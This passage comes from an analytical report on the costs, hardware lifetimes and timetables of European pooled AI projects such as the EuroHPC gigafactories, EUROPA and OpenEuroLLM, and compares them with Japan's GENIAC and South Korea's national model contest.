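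Old chips still work, so buyers need to know how long they will stay profitable. An investor quoted by Fortune in 2025 estimated one or two years. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman, an investment analyst, put the real life of AI hardware well below the five or six years in the cloud companies' accounts, and contrasted it with 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway track. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash, expects two to three years. The National Law Review reports his estimate that using that figure would cut the cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. The companies disagree with one another. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own.

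The physical evidence favours longer chip lives. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google and Microsoft have kept chips in their clouds for seven to nine years and retired them for reasons other than failure. An American research centre had to replace fewer than 1 per cent of its Nvidia chips a year.

A working chip can be worthless if newer ones do the same job for much less electricity. Rental prices are a better guide to a chip's value, and they rose for most of 2026. In October Andreessen Horowitz reported that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that every chip the firm tracked rented for at least 9 per cent more than a steady six-year decline in value would imply. Observer reports that some customers renewing leases on older chips agreed to pay up to twice the original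 rate.

Chip rents can rise while token prices fall if better software gets more out of each chip. After a 60 per cent fall in token prices, a chip earns as much as before only if it produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour (1 ÷ 0.4). Demand has to grow as well. Epoch AI researchers estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

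The chips' long lives may therefore depend on a shortage. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently said that chips would probably last eight years or more. He also said that a gigawatt of computing costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. On those figures, a buyer would recover the price in 15 months, too soon for the dispute about useful life to matter. But Nvidia sells the chips, and the calculation ignores running costs.

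How long the computing equipment stays useful makes a large difference to a buyer without a long queue of customers. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the chips and other computing equipment last only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

### Sites and power

Companies take the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits. The buildings last for decades, but no site stays the largest for long. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a consortium that opens a copy of today's largest site in two years will have about a fifth of the power of the largest site then (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3). Computing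 capacity doubles every seven months because chips also improve. At that rate, a copy that used today's chips would have about 9 per cent of the largest site's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. The building is a safer investment than the chips, though how safe depends on its design. Money Morning's *When AI Factories Age Out Before the Next One Opens* (2026), an article in an investment newsletter, warns that a hall designed for the cooling and power density of one generation of chips may not suit the next.

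Power is slow to arrive but makes up a small part of the total cost. In many American cities, Money Morning reports, new sites must wait years for a grid connection. Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use imply that a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the total. If the chips are already in place, one month without power wastes about $0.7 billion, more than a year's electricity costs. Money Morning also cites an estimate that companies will build only about 84 of more than 150 gigawatts of announced capacity by 2030.

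Power supply is the layer that most resembles the French nuclear programme. The equipment lasts for decades, engineers can specify exactly what it must deliver, and a government can influence how quickly it arrives.

### Staff

The leading laboratories employ few people for what they earn. In May 2026 Anthropic earned about $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any large listed technology company, according to Epoch AI. Computing and infrastructure made up a little over half of Anthropic's costs in the first half of the year, and Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from the rest.

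Staff carry their knowledge from one model to the next, but some of it goes out of date quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Teams expert only in the older kind of training had to learn a new method within months.

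### Who pays

Five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) supply most of the money for chips and sites. FactSet (2026) expected them to invest more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year. In July, Wall Street's forecast for AI investment in 2026 was about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), or about $2 billion a day. The first phase of the European Future AI Initiative is meant to raise more than €1 billion, which equals roughly half a day of that spending.

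Those companies are close to investing more cash than their operations generate. Epoch AI found from their SEC filings that investment was growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash by about 23 per cent. At those rates, investment would exceed operating cash by the third quarter of 2026. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

Outside investors have so far covered the difference. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Nvidia also backs some of its customers with guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to rent space.

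Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of that loss was an accounting charge, because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*). The operating loss was $693 million, compared with $8.1 billion in the whole of 2025.

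The company's operating losses since 2023 total about $12.3 billion. Private investors funded it despite those losses, leaving it with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Frontier AI companies can therefore raise the private money that Airbus could not, at least if they are already near the front.

Spending is still accelerating. Anthropic's computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half, and Epoch AI estimates that the bill has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $441 billion in commitments by Anthropic, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is many times Anthropic's present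 revenue.

### How quickly a model must pay for itself

Suppose a model costs $1 billion and a better one displaces it after six months. To recover that cost, it must earn about $167 million a month after running costs. An aircraft that costs $25 billion to develop, as the A380 did, and sells for thirty years needs only about $69 million a month. These figures are illustrative and ignore interest.

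Interest changes the comparison. At 8.7 per cent a year, the rate Gellman Research Associates used for Airbus, the aircraft needs about $190 million a month and the model about $171 million. The two are equal at about 7.5 per cent. A fast-moving model is therefore not necessarily the heavier burden for a commercial investor, and the aircraft looked cheap partly because a government did not charge a full rate of interest.

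Delay, however, harms the model much more than the aircraft. If the model reaches customers two months late and its successor still arrives on time, it has four months to recover its cost and must earn $250 million a month. An aircraft that is two years late must earn about $74 million a month instead of $69 million, again ignoring interest.

The model would also need about 8.3 million subscribers from the first day to bring in $167 million a month, at $20 a month each and ignoring the cost of serving them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so $167 million would be only 3 per cent of its monthly revenue. An established laboratory can replace its model twice a year because it already has customers, but a newcomer would have to win them within weeks.

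Falling prices make the first weeks even more important. If the model's earnings fell 13-fold a year, in line with the cost of a given score, they would have to start at about $296 million a month to average $167 million. By the sixth month they would fall to about $82 million.

This calculation overstates the monthly revenue a developer needs, because a model keeps selling after it loses first place, and a developer can often release several versions from one expensive round of training. If three versions share the $1 billion and are on sale for 18 months in total, they need to earn about $56 million a month to recover it. However, the $1 billion leaves out failed experiments and the salaries of the people who ran them.

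### What outlasts a model

A developer that retires a model keeps its training data, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a record of what did not work. A newcomer that downloads open weights gets none of these unless the developer publishes them too. Epoch AI argues that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep a market advantage, because models that run on a home computer catch up within a year. The company has to keep improving its models or offer something alongside them that competitors lack.

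PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost for customers of switching suppliers lasts longer. It considers Anthropic's real advantage to be Claude Code, its programming tool, which large companies have built into how they test and release software.

A model can also help to build its successor. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that this is the core of the company's business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents to write code. Their use of these agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

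Even a small effect of this kind would add up. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build its first model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 10 per cent. Its first five models would take about 24.6 months. A competitor that started at the same point without this speedup would need 30 months, leaving it nearly a generation behind.

The competitor could avoid most of that loss by renting the leader's coding agents, which are on sale to anyone. The leader's advantage would then come only from its unreleased models, its staff's skill in using them, and having enough chips to test the ideas they produce. Nobody outside the laboratories can yet measure how large that advantage is, but it is a reason to doubt that a project can stay out of the field for several years and then join at the level the leaders have reached by then.

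### Is more computing power a roadmap?

The chipmakers' roadmaps set numerical targets years ahead, and some AI trends look similar. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of computing power "the key to AI progress". The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in almost a straight line since September 2024. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every three months, and that the rate hardly changes if only cheap solutions count.

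At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a project that needs 18 months to deliver a model should aim about 21 points above today's best. GPT-5.5 came eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored under 9 points higher.

But the trend depends on methods that can't be predicted from it. A project that fixed its plans in September 2024 around models without step-by-step reasoning would have gained 12 points in two years, at 6 points a year, while the frontier gained 28. It would have finished more than a year behind, however reliably it had added computing power. A pooled AI project could leave the choice of method open, as the chip roadmaps did, only if it funded several methods at once, which would cost much more than a research budget usually allows.

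A score is also a poor specification. A machine maker could work out what to build from the chip planners' targets, but an engineer can't work out what data to collect or how to change the training from a target of fourteen more points on an index. A higher score doesn't guarantee a useful model either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its index.

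AI laboratories compete on the research itself, so they have less reason than the chipmakers had to write a shared roadmap. Anthropic, at least, is no more willing than the chipmakers were to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's filing that the company would not adopt most measures for pacing AI development unless the rest of the industry did too.

The numbers for chips, buildings and power are more predictable, since suppliers need to know only how much capacity to provide. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the large cloud companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they invested $156.1 billion. Longer-term forecasts have been less accurate. In January Wall Street expected about $485 billion of AI investment for 2026, and by July it expected about $730 billion. A consortium that sized its site to match the January forecast would have planned for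 only two-thirds of the spending expected in July.

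## Timetables of Europe's pooled AI projects

European governments pool much of their public AI computing through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body that the EU runs with participating countries. EuroHPC buys supercomputers and allocates time on them to researchers and companies. Since 2024 it has also organised AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help small companies use it. It is now choosing consortia to build much larger AI gigafactories. Two other projects, OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA, use public supercomputers to train open models.

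The table lists each project's dates alongside the length of a product generation in its field. For JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, the lag starts at the contract. For the gigafactories it starts at the bid deadline, and for EUROPA at either the call or the award.

| Project | Announced | Call | Award or contract | In use | Lag | Generation | Lag ÷ generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
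| JUPITER | June 2022 | 2023 | October 2023 | September 2025 | 23 months | 18–24 months | 1.0–1.3 |
| AI factories | January 2024 | September 2024 | December 2024 to October 2025 | Some by November 2026 | Varies by site | 12 months | Varies by site |
| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | July 2026 | Expected in 2027 | September 2028 to May 2029 | 21–27 months | 12 months | 1.8–2.3 |
| OpenEuroLLM | February 2025 | Before 2025 | Early 2025 | Test models in 2025, last models due by 2028 | No single freeze | 3–10 months | Unknown |
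| EUROPA | February 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Mid-2027 if it uses its full year of computing | 12–16 months | 3–10 months | 1.2–5.3 |
| Paris pledge | December 2026 | None | None | No date | Unknown | Varies by project | Unknown |

JUPITER was about one chip generation behind when it arrived, as expected from its lag. EuroHPC ordered it with Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Nvidia was already selling their successor when Germany inaugurated the machine. It still ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list covers only machines whose owners submit test results, and most private AI companies do not.

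The AI factories have started unevenly. EuroHPC JU (2024) opened the calls in September 2024 and chose 19 sites over the next 13 months. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said that some were running and others were still under construction (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*). EuroHPC was still looking for a supplier for the Dutch factory in 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer*).

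### What the gigafactory call offers

Ursula von der Leyen proposed four or five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each in February 2025, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The call that opened on 30 July 2026 allows up to seven. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these terms for each project:

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
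|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum computing power, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum computing power, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power for computing equipment, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

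An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a consortium that buys newer chips needs fewer of them. If a 2028 chip did the work of five H100s, 20,000 of them would meet the tender's highest minimum. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes each site as having at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, far more than the tender requires.

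The EU could spend €5 billion (4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion). Participating countries must at least match this, which brings the total to the advertised €10 billion. The EU has committed only €1 billion, for phase 1. The rest depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed.

The EU will also pay no more than 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a Lot 2 consortium would have to buy about €5.9 billion of equipment, more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC JU gives as the minimum cost of a whole site. At a €5 billion site, equipment would cost €3.4 billion if it made up 68 per cent of the total, as in an Epoch AI estimate for a gigawatt site. The EU and national governments could together pay at most 34 per cent of that €3.4 billion, which is about €1.2 billion, or 23 per cent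 of the site's total cost.

Governments will buy computing time but will not own the machines. They will agree the price in advance and pay in instalments over the five years after a site opens. Some of that time will come with managed tools for building models, and the rest as ready-made AI services for public offices and small firms. The consortium pays to build and run the site, and sells the remaining capacity to other customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the government purchases as guaranteed demand and reports that a regulation of January 2026 also allowed direct contributions.

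This arrangement is closer to NASA's cargo contracts with SpaceX than to Airbus's launch aid, because the public pays for a working service. But NASA paid SpaceX as the company passed development milestones. A gigafactory consortium receives nothing until its site passes a technical audit, so it must raise all the construction money first.

If computing gets cheaper, the agreed price protects the consortium, and the public buyers bear the loss on their share. For phase 2, EuroHPC requires only that the price per unit of computing not exceed the original price. If better chips cut the cost of computing 1.5-fold a year, the hypothetical rate used earlier, a price that stayed level for five years would end up 7.6 times the market rate (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6).

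Splitting the project into phases shortens the time between choosing most of the chips and using them. Bidders must give full technical details for phase 1 but only a credible roadmap for phase 2, because EuroHPC accepts that the technology will change. Once the new money arrives, a consortium has up to 12 months to expand. It therefore commits to the buildings and power supply early, and to the phase 2 chips about one chip generation or less before use.

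*The AI Gigafactory*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, warns that hardware bought now could be out of date before the sites open in 2028. This risk applies mainly to phase 1. Bidders have to quote a price for each type of chip, so they must choose the types up to two years before opening. They can reduce the risk by choosing chips that Nvidia has announced but not yet released, much as equipment makers once planned their products around the chip industry's roadmap.

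### Why the sites will open so late

If consortia sign contracts at the end of March 2027 and use the full 18 months allowed for construction, the first sites will open in September 2028, nearly 44 months after the announcement. Bids are due almost 23 months after the announcement, choosing the winners takes three months and construction takes 18. Private companies take almost two years to build their largest sites, so the construction schedule is reasonable, and most of the extra time comes from organising the project.

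The Commission expected four or five participants for its AI gigafactories, but 77 projects covering 60 locations came forward in 2025. The dates slipped repeatedly. The Commission had hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Mobile Europe later reported a plan to open the formal call in early 2026, but it opened in July, with a deadline of 12 November.

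EuroHPC moved that deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported three weeks before the original date. The lack of bids at that stage is weak evidence of low interest, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment. In November EuroHPC gave Lot 1 bidders until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It later moved the Lot 2 deadline to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

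Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for it, because several countries and companies had to arrange finance and contracts together. She hoped to start the projects within a year. If the last contracts are signed as late as November 2027, the sites they cover may not open until May 2029.

Companies have also lost interest. In June, The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that about ten candidates remained, down from 70. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos left a consortium led by the German builder Hochtief in early December, according to three insiders cited by Handelsblatt, whose reporting is relayed in Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. Spain's consortium still included Santander, Telefónica and the building group ACS.

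The main worry is demand. Industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They also objected to dividing capacity equally between training and using models, because they put current demand at about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent use. The tender's equal division is less strict than they suggest. It splits the time governments buy under the first Lot 1 contracts between development tools and ready-made services, and later contracts can change it. Three participants in the application process also described growing scepticism about the business model, though anonymous bidders may be complaining in the hope of better terms.

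The German internet industry association eco had raised the same doubt a year earlier, when it told Science Business that European AI companies did not need 100,000 chips in one place "in the first step". Public money may also pay for sites that companies would have built anyway. České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it even if its gigafactory bid fails, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

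### Gigafactories and private sites

Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100 chips running in Memphis by September 2024, five months before von der Leyen announced sites of that size. It installed them in an existing factory building in about four months. At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would together have 930 megawatts of power for computing equipment (4 × 120 + 3 × 150), slightly less than a single one-gigawatt private site.

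Private companies are also building on a large scale in Europe. SoftBank's €75 billion plan for France is two and a half times the roughly €30 billion that Brussels hopes the gigafactories will attract from governments and investors. On one day in November 2025, Microsoft and Google committed more than €14 billion to data centres in Portugal and Germany, according to Mobile Europe.

European companies are buying chips without waiting for the programme. Mistral, the French AI company, borrowed $830 million in early 2026 for a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. If each chip is equivalent to two H100s, the site already exceeds the phase 1 minimum for Lot 1.

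Size matters less if the aim is strategic autonomy. A European-controlled organisation must lead each consortium, and the site's operating data must stay under EU law, but large customers, including American cloud companies, can run their part of a site without following all of the same rules. The chips will also be mostly American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to The Brussels Times. A gigafactory could protect a European hospital's data from a foreign court and still need US permission to import the next generation of chips.

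### EUROPA and OpenEuroLLM

The Commission ran its model competition much faster than the gigafactory call. It opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and announced the winner about four months later, on 19 June. The winning consortium, EUROPA, is led by the Italian company Domyn and will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

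The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) confirms that the prize is "up to 2.5%" of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. It also required a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion weights and suggested a mixture-of-experts design, which costs less to run because it uses only part of the model for each request.

In a year, that share could perform roughly 15 trillion trillion training operations. This assumes that EuroHPC's machines together equal two JUPITERs, or 48,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a 2.5 per cent share 1,200. It also assumes that training uses 40 per cent of the roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second that an H100 can do. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10 trillion trillion operations, and its speculative figure for Grok 4 was 500 trillion trillion.

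EUROPA might therefore have enough computing for one model like DeepSeek's, but little for failed experiments. It would also be slow, since a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do EUROPA's year of work in four and a half days, then use the results to correct the next attempt. EuroHPC could give the project more computing, but it also has to serve climate researchers, biologists and others. On the same assumptions, giving EUROPA every EuroHPC machine for a year would produce about 600 trillion trillion operations, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.

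The Commission wants EUROPA's model to outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. If EUROPA uses its full year, it will finish 16 months after the call. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 19 points in that time. Setting a minimum size does not ensure good results, since one open model with 27 billion weights scored within a point of far larger ones in August 2026. In June the Commission said EUROPA's model had yet to be built, so there was no score to compare. According to aicentral, choosing one winner also leaves the strategy without a substitute if EUROPA fails.

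OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague. Its budget was €37.4 million, of which the EU paid about €20 million, not counting time on public supercomputers. That is around 4 per cent of the cost of a large commercial model. Its final models are due by 2028.

OpenEuroLLM's early releases were small models of about two billion weights, each trained mainly on one language. The minimum size for EUROPA is 200 times that. The small models were not meant to compete with ChatGPT; researchers use them to compare training datasets. The project spreads its releases over three years, so its partners can change methods between them, which a project that delivers only one model cannot do. But OpenEuroLLM will not keep up with companies that spend more on a single model than its entire budget.

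Both projects have a stronger case in smaller languages. Developers have little text to train on in Maltese or Irish, for example, and little commercial reason to collect more. A public project can collect more text and publish the data. Other developers could then train on it even if the project's own model trails the leaders, and after that model is out of date.

### What public computing has taught European developers

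The best evidence that public computing is useful comes from private companies that used it early. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Bologna, for their help. The model had 7 billion weights and beat the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on the tests Mistral published. It was then one of the best open models of its size, although OpenAI's GPT-4 was far more capable.

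According to Distill Intelligence's *Domyn selected by European Commission to lead frontier AI*, Domyn similarly trained an open model with 10 billion weights on Leonardo before the Commission chose it to build one 40 times as large. Training on thousands of chips teaches engineers to find faults, divide the work and restart after failures, skills that stay useful after the model is obsolete.

This evidence is limited because Mistral also rented chips from an American cloud company, and nobody can say how much later it would have succeeded without Leonardo. Companies can also leave Europe's control, as Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI developers, did when the Canadian company Cohere bought it in April 2026.

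Critics of public computing can accept that it trains people and still object to its timing. A researcher who gets time on JUPITER today works with chips a generation or more behind those at a leading laboratory. This lag is a serious disadvantage in selling a model, though it matters little for learning to train one. Small, early allocations of public computing served Mistral well because it then raised private money and bought its own chips. EUROPA's computing comes as a single one-year award, and the consortium would need a comparable source of money to train a successor model.

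The AI factories probably suit this training role better than the gigafactories. Their 19 sites and 13 smaller partner centres offer free help to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A team that wants to learn needs a few hundred chips and experienced support staff soon, so 100,000 chips promised for 2029 would help it little.

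### The Paris pledge

On 3 December 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, announced that eight European companies would work together on AI. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens made the pledge at a two-day conference in Paris, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The pledge is separate from the European Future AI Initiative, which seven governments launched the same week.

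The companies will work in smaller groups. Mistral and ASML plan to build computing capacity for advanced models. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens plan centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots. BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles, and Airbus will work with Mistral on aircraft with lower emissions. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. Wall Street expected roughly that much AI investment every day and a half in 2026.

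Most of the pledge's partners do different jobs, an advantage that Unidata lacked. An aircraft maker and a carmaker can share a model for simulating airflow without helping a competitor. The partners also bring their own demand. If BMW's engineers use a model every day, its developers get regular feedback without first having to win customers from ChatGPT.

Hürriyet Daily News reports no delivery dates or budget for the eight companies' own projects, so nobody can calculate a lag. The French presidency, which sponsors the pledge, says the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035. The companies can start work without a joint tender, which should save them the two years the gigafactories spent before bidding. They can also withdraw easily, since Hürriyet Daily News mentions no penalty for doing so.

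## Forms of pooling designed for a fast field

The eight companies in Paris can start quickly because they have settled little in advance. Governments that want a larger role can keep the lag short by paying only for the layers that change slowly, holding a contest in short rounds, giving one laboratory a lasting budget and letting it change its plans, or accepting a delay of some months and working with open models. South Korea, Japan, Germany and Switzerland have each started at least one such programme.

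### Pooling only power, sites and computing

Suppose a consortium signs contracts for land, a grid connection and a building two years before opening, and the building stays useful for 20 years. The lag is a tenth of the building's useful life. If a new generation of chips comes out every year, chips chosen along with the building would be two generations old at opening, but chips that tenants order themselves six months before opening would be only half a generation old. The agreement doesn't cover models, so competing firms can replace theirs whenever they like.

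Leaving out the chips also makes the shared cost much smaller. On Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs about $1.4 billion without computing equipment and $4.4 billion with it. But the tenants must pay the other $3 billion, and bidders for the gigafactories already doubt that enough European firms want to rent computing, let alone buy the chips. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, could pool their work on equipment and compete on products because each already had factories and customers.

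A government can also subsidise computing without building anything. Japan has done this since February 2024 through GENIAC, a programme of its economy ministry, METI, and the state funding agency NEDO. Companies train their own models, and the state helps them find and pay for computing power. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists three completed cycles of seven or eight months each and 16 projects chosen for a fourth. Companies apply afresh for each cycle, so they don't have to stay with the chips or methods of the last one.

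Nineteen companies presented results from GENIAC's second cycle in June 2025 (GENIAC, 2025). The programme is good evidence that a ministry can keep to short cycles, but weaker evidence about quality, because METI's list gives dates and projects without common test scores. Renting also exposes the programme to rising prices. If rents double, as some did when leases on older chips came up for renewal in 2026, a fixed subsidy buys half as much computing.

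In an appendix to their "Airbus for AI" proposal, Tan and colleagues suggest that a country could instead treat large computing centres as a public utility, like a water network. A regulator would let the owner earn a set return on the equipment and require it to offer everyone affordable access. Because AI goes out of date much faster than a dam or pipeline, the owner would be allowed to recover its costs in two or three years. Based on Epoch AI's figures for a three-year life, users would then pay about 50% more. If the chips lasted longer, early users would have subsidised later ones.

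None of these arrangements creates companies that can use the computing power. Mistral could use Leonardo well because its founders already knew how to train models.

### Contests in short rounds

South Korea's science ministry started a contest in June 2025 to build home-grown models that perform about 95 per cent as well as the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The ministry supplied the teams with chips and planned to eliminate some teams in each round until two remained.

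| Date | The ministry's decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chose five teams | 5 |
| January 2026 | Cut Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Added Motif Technologies after a further call | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cut Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Will choose the finalists | 2 |

Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, was eliminated partly because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry wanted independent models. Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms* reported that the ministry had moved the final cut forward from February 2027 to the end of 2026, but by October the ministry was again planning for February.

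Each team had to fix its plans for only six or seven months at a time. With model generations of three to ten months, that is a lag of 0.6 to 2.3 generations, compared with up to 5.3 for EUROPA. The models still fell well short of the target. The table compares their scores on Artificial Analysis's index, from Lee Gyu-lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, with the 60 points that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored in June.

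| Team | Model | Score | Share of Fable 5's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 78% | Cut |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 62% | Continued |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 58% | Continued |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 52% | Continued |

A model would have needed 57 points to reach 95 per cent of Fable 5's score. The percentages are only a rough guide, because a model with half the points isn't necessarily half as useful.

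The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index. It awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' ratings, and the index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. If the ministry converted the index in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points (25 × 0.16). The best and worst user ratings were five points apart, enough to cancel that lead. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung called Motif's technology world-class but said its model had rated lower for usability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but was not reinstated.

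Judges can reasonably prefer a more usable model, especially since developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks. Artificial Analysis found no proof that anyone did so here. But a contest depends on the judges picking the right teams, and the margins in this one were so small that a slightly different weighting might have changed the result.

The contest also divided a small budget. In the third round, each team receives six months of chip rental worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), around 3 per cent of the cost of one large commercial model. Ryu said the gap with the leaders had widened since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. The ministry asked the teams whether to give them more chips and let them compete, or pool everything. The teams answered that competing at the frontier would require pooling (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).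 The government now plans a separate pooled project, and the finalists can either join it or adapt their models for particular industries.

That change of course supports using short rounds, because the government learned within about a year that its first plan was too small. But it also left companies unsure what support they would get. Ryu admitted that elimination had stigmatised the losers. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that the question should now be how to develop more possibilities instead of whom to cut (reported by Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다"*).

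Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is running a contest in which applicants had to propose a method that promised at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure, such as energy use or the amount of data needed. They didn't have to match existing models. Jano Costard, who heads the agency's contests, argues in SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. The idea resembles Keun Lee's advice to enter when a technology changes, but nobody knows when the next change will come or whether any of the ten teams has found it.

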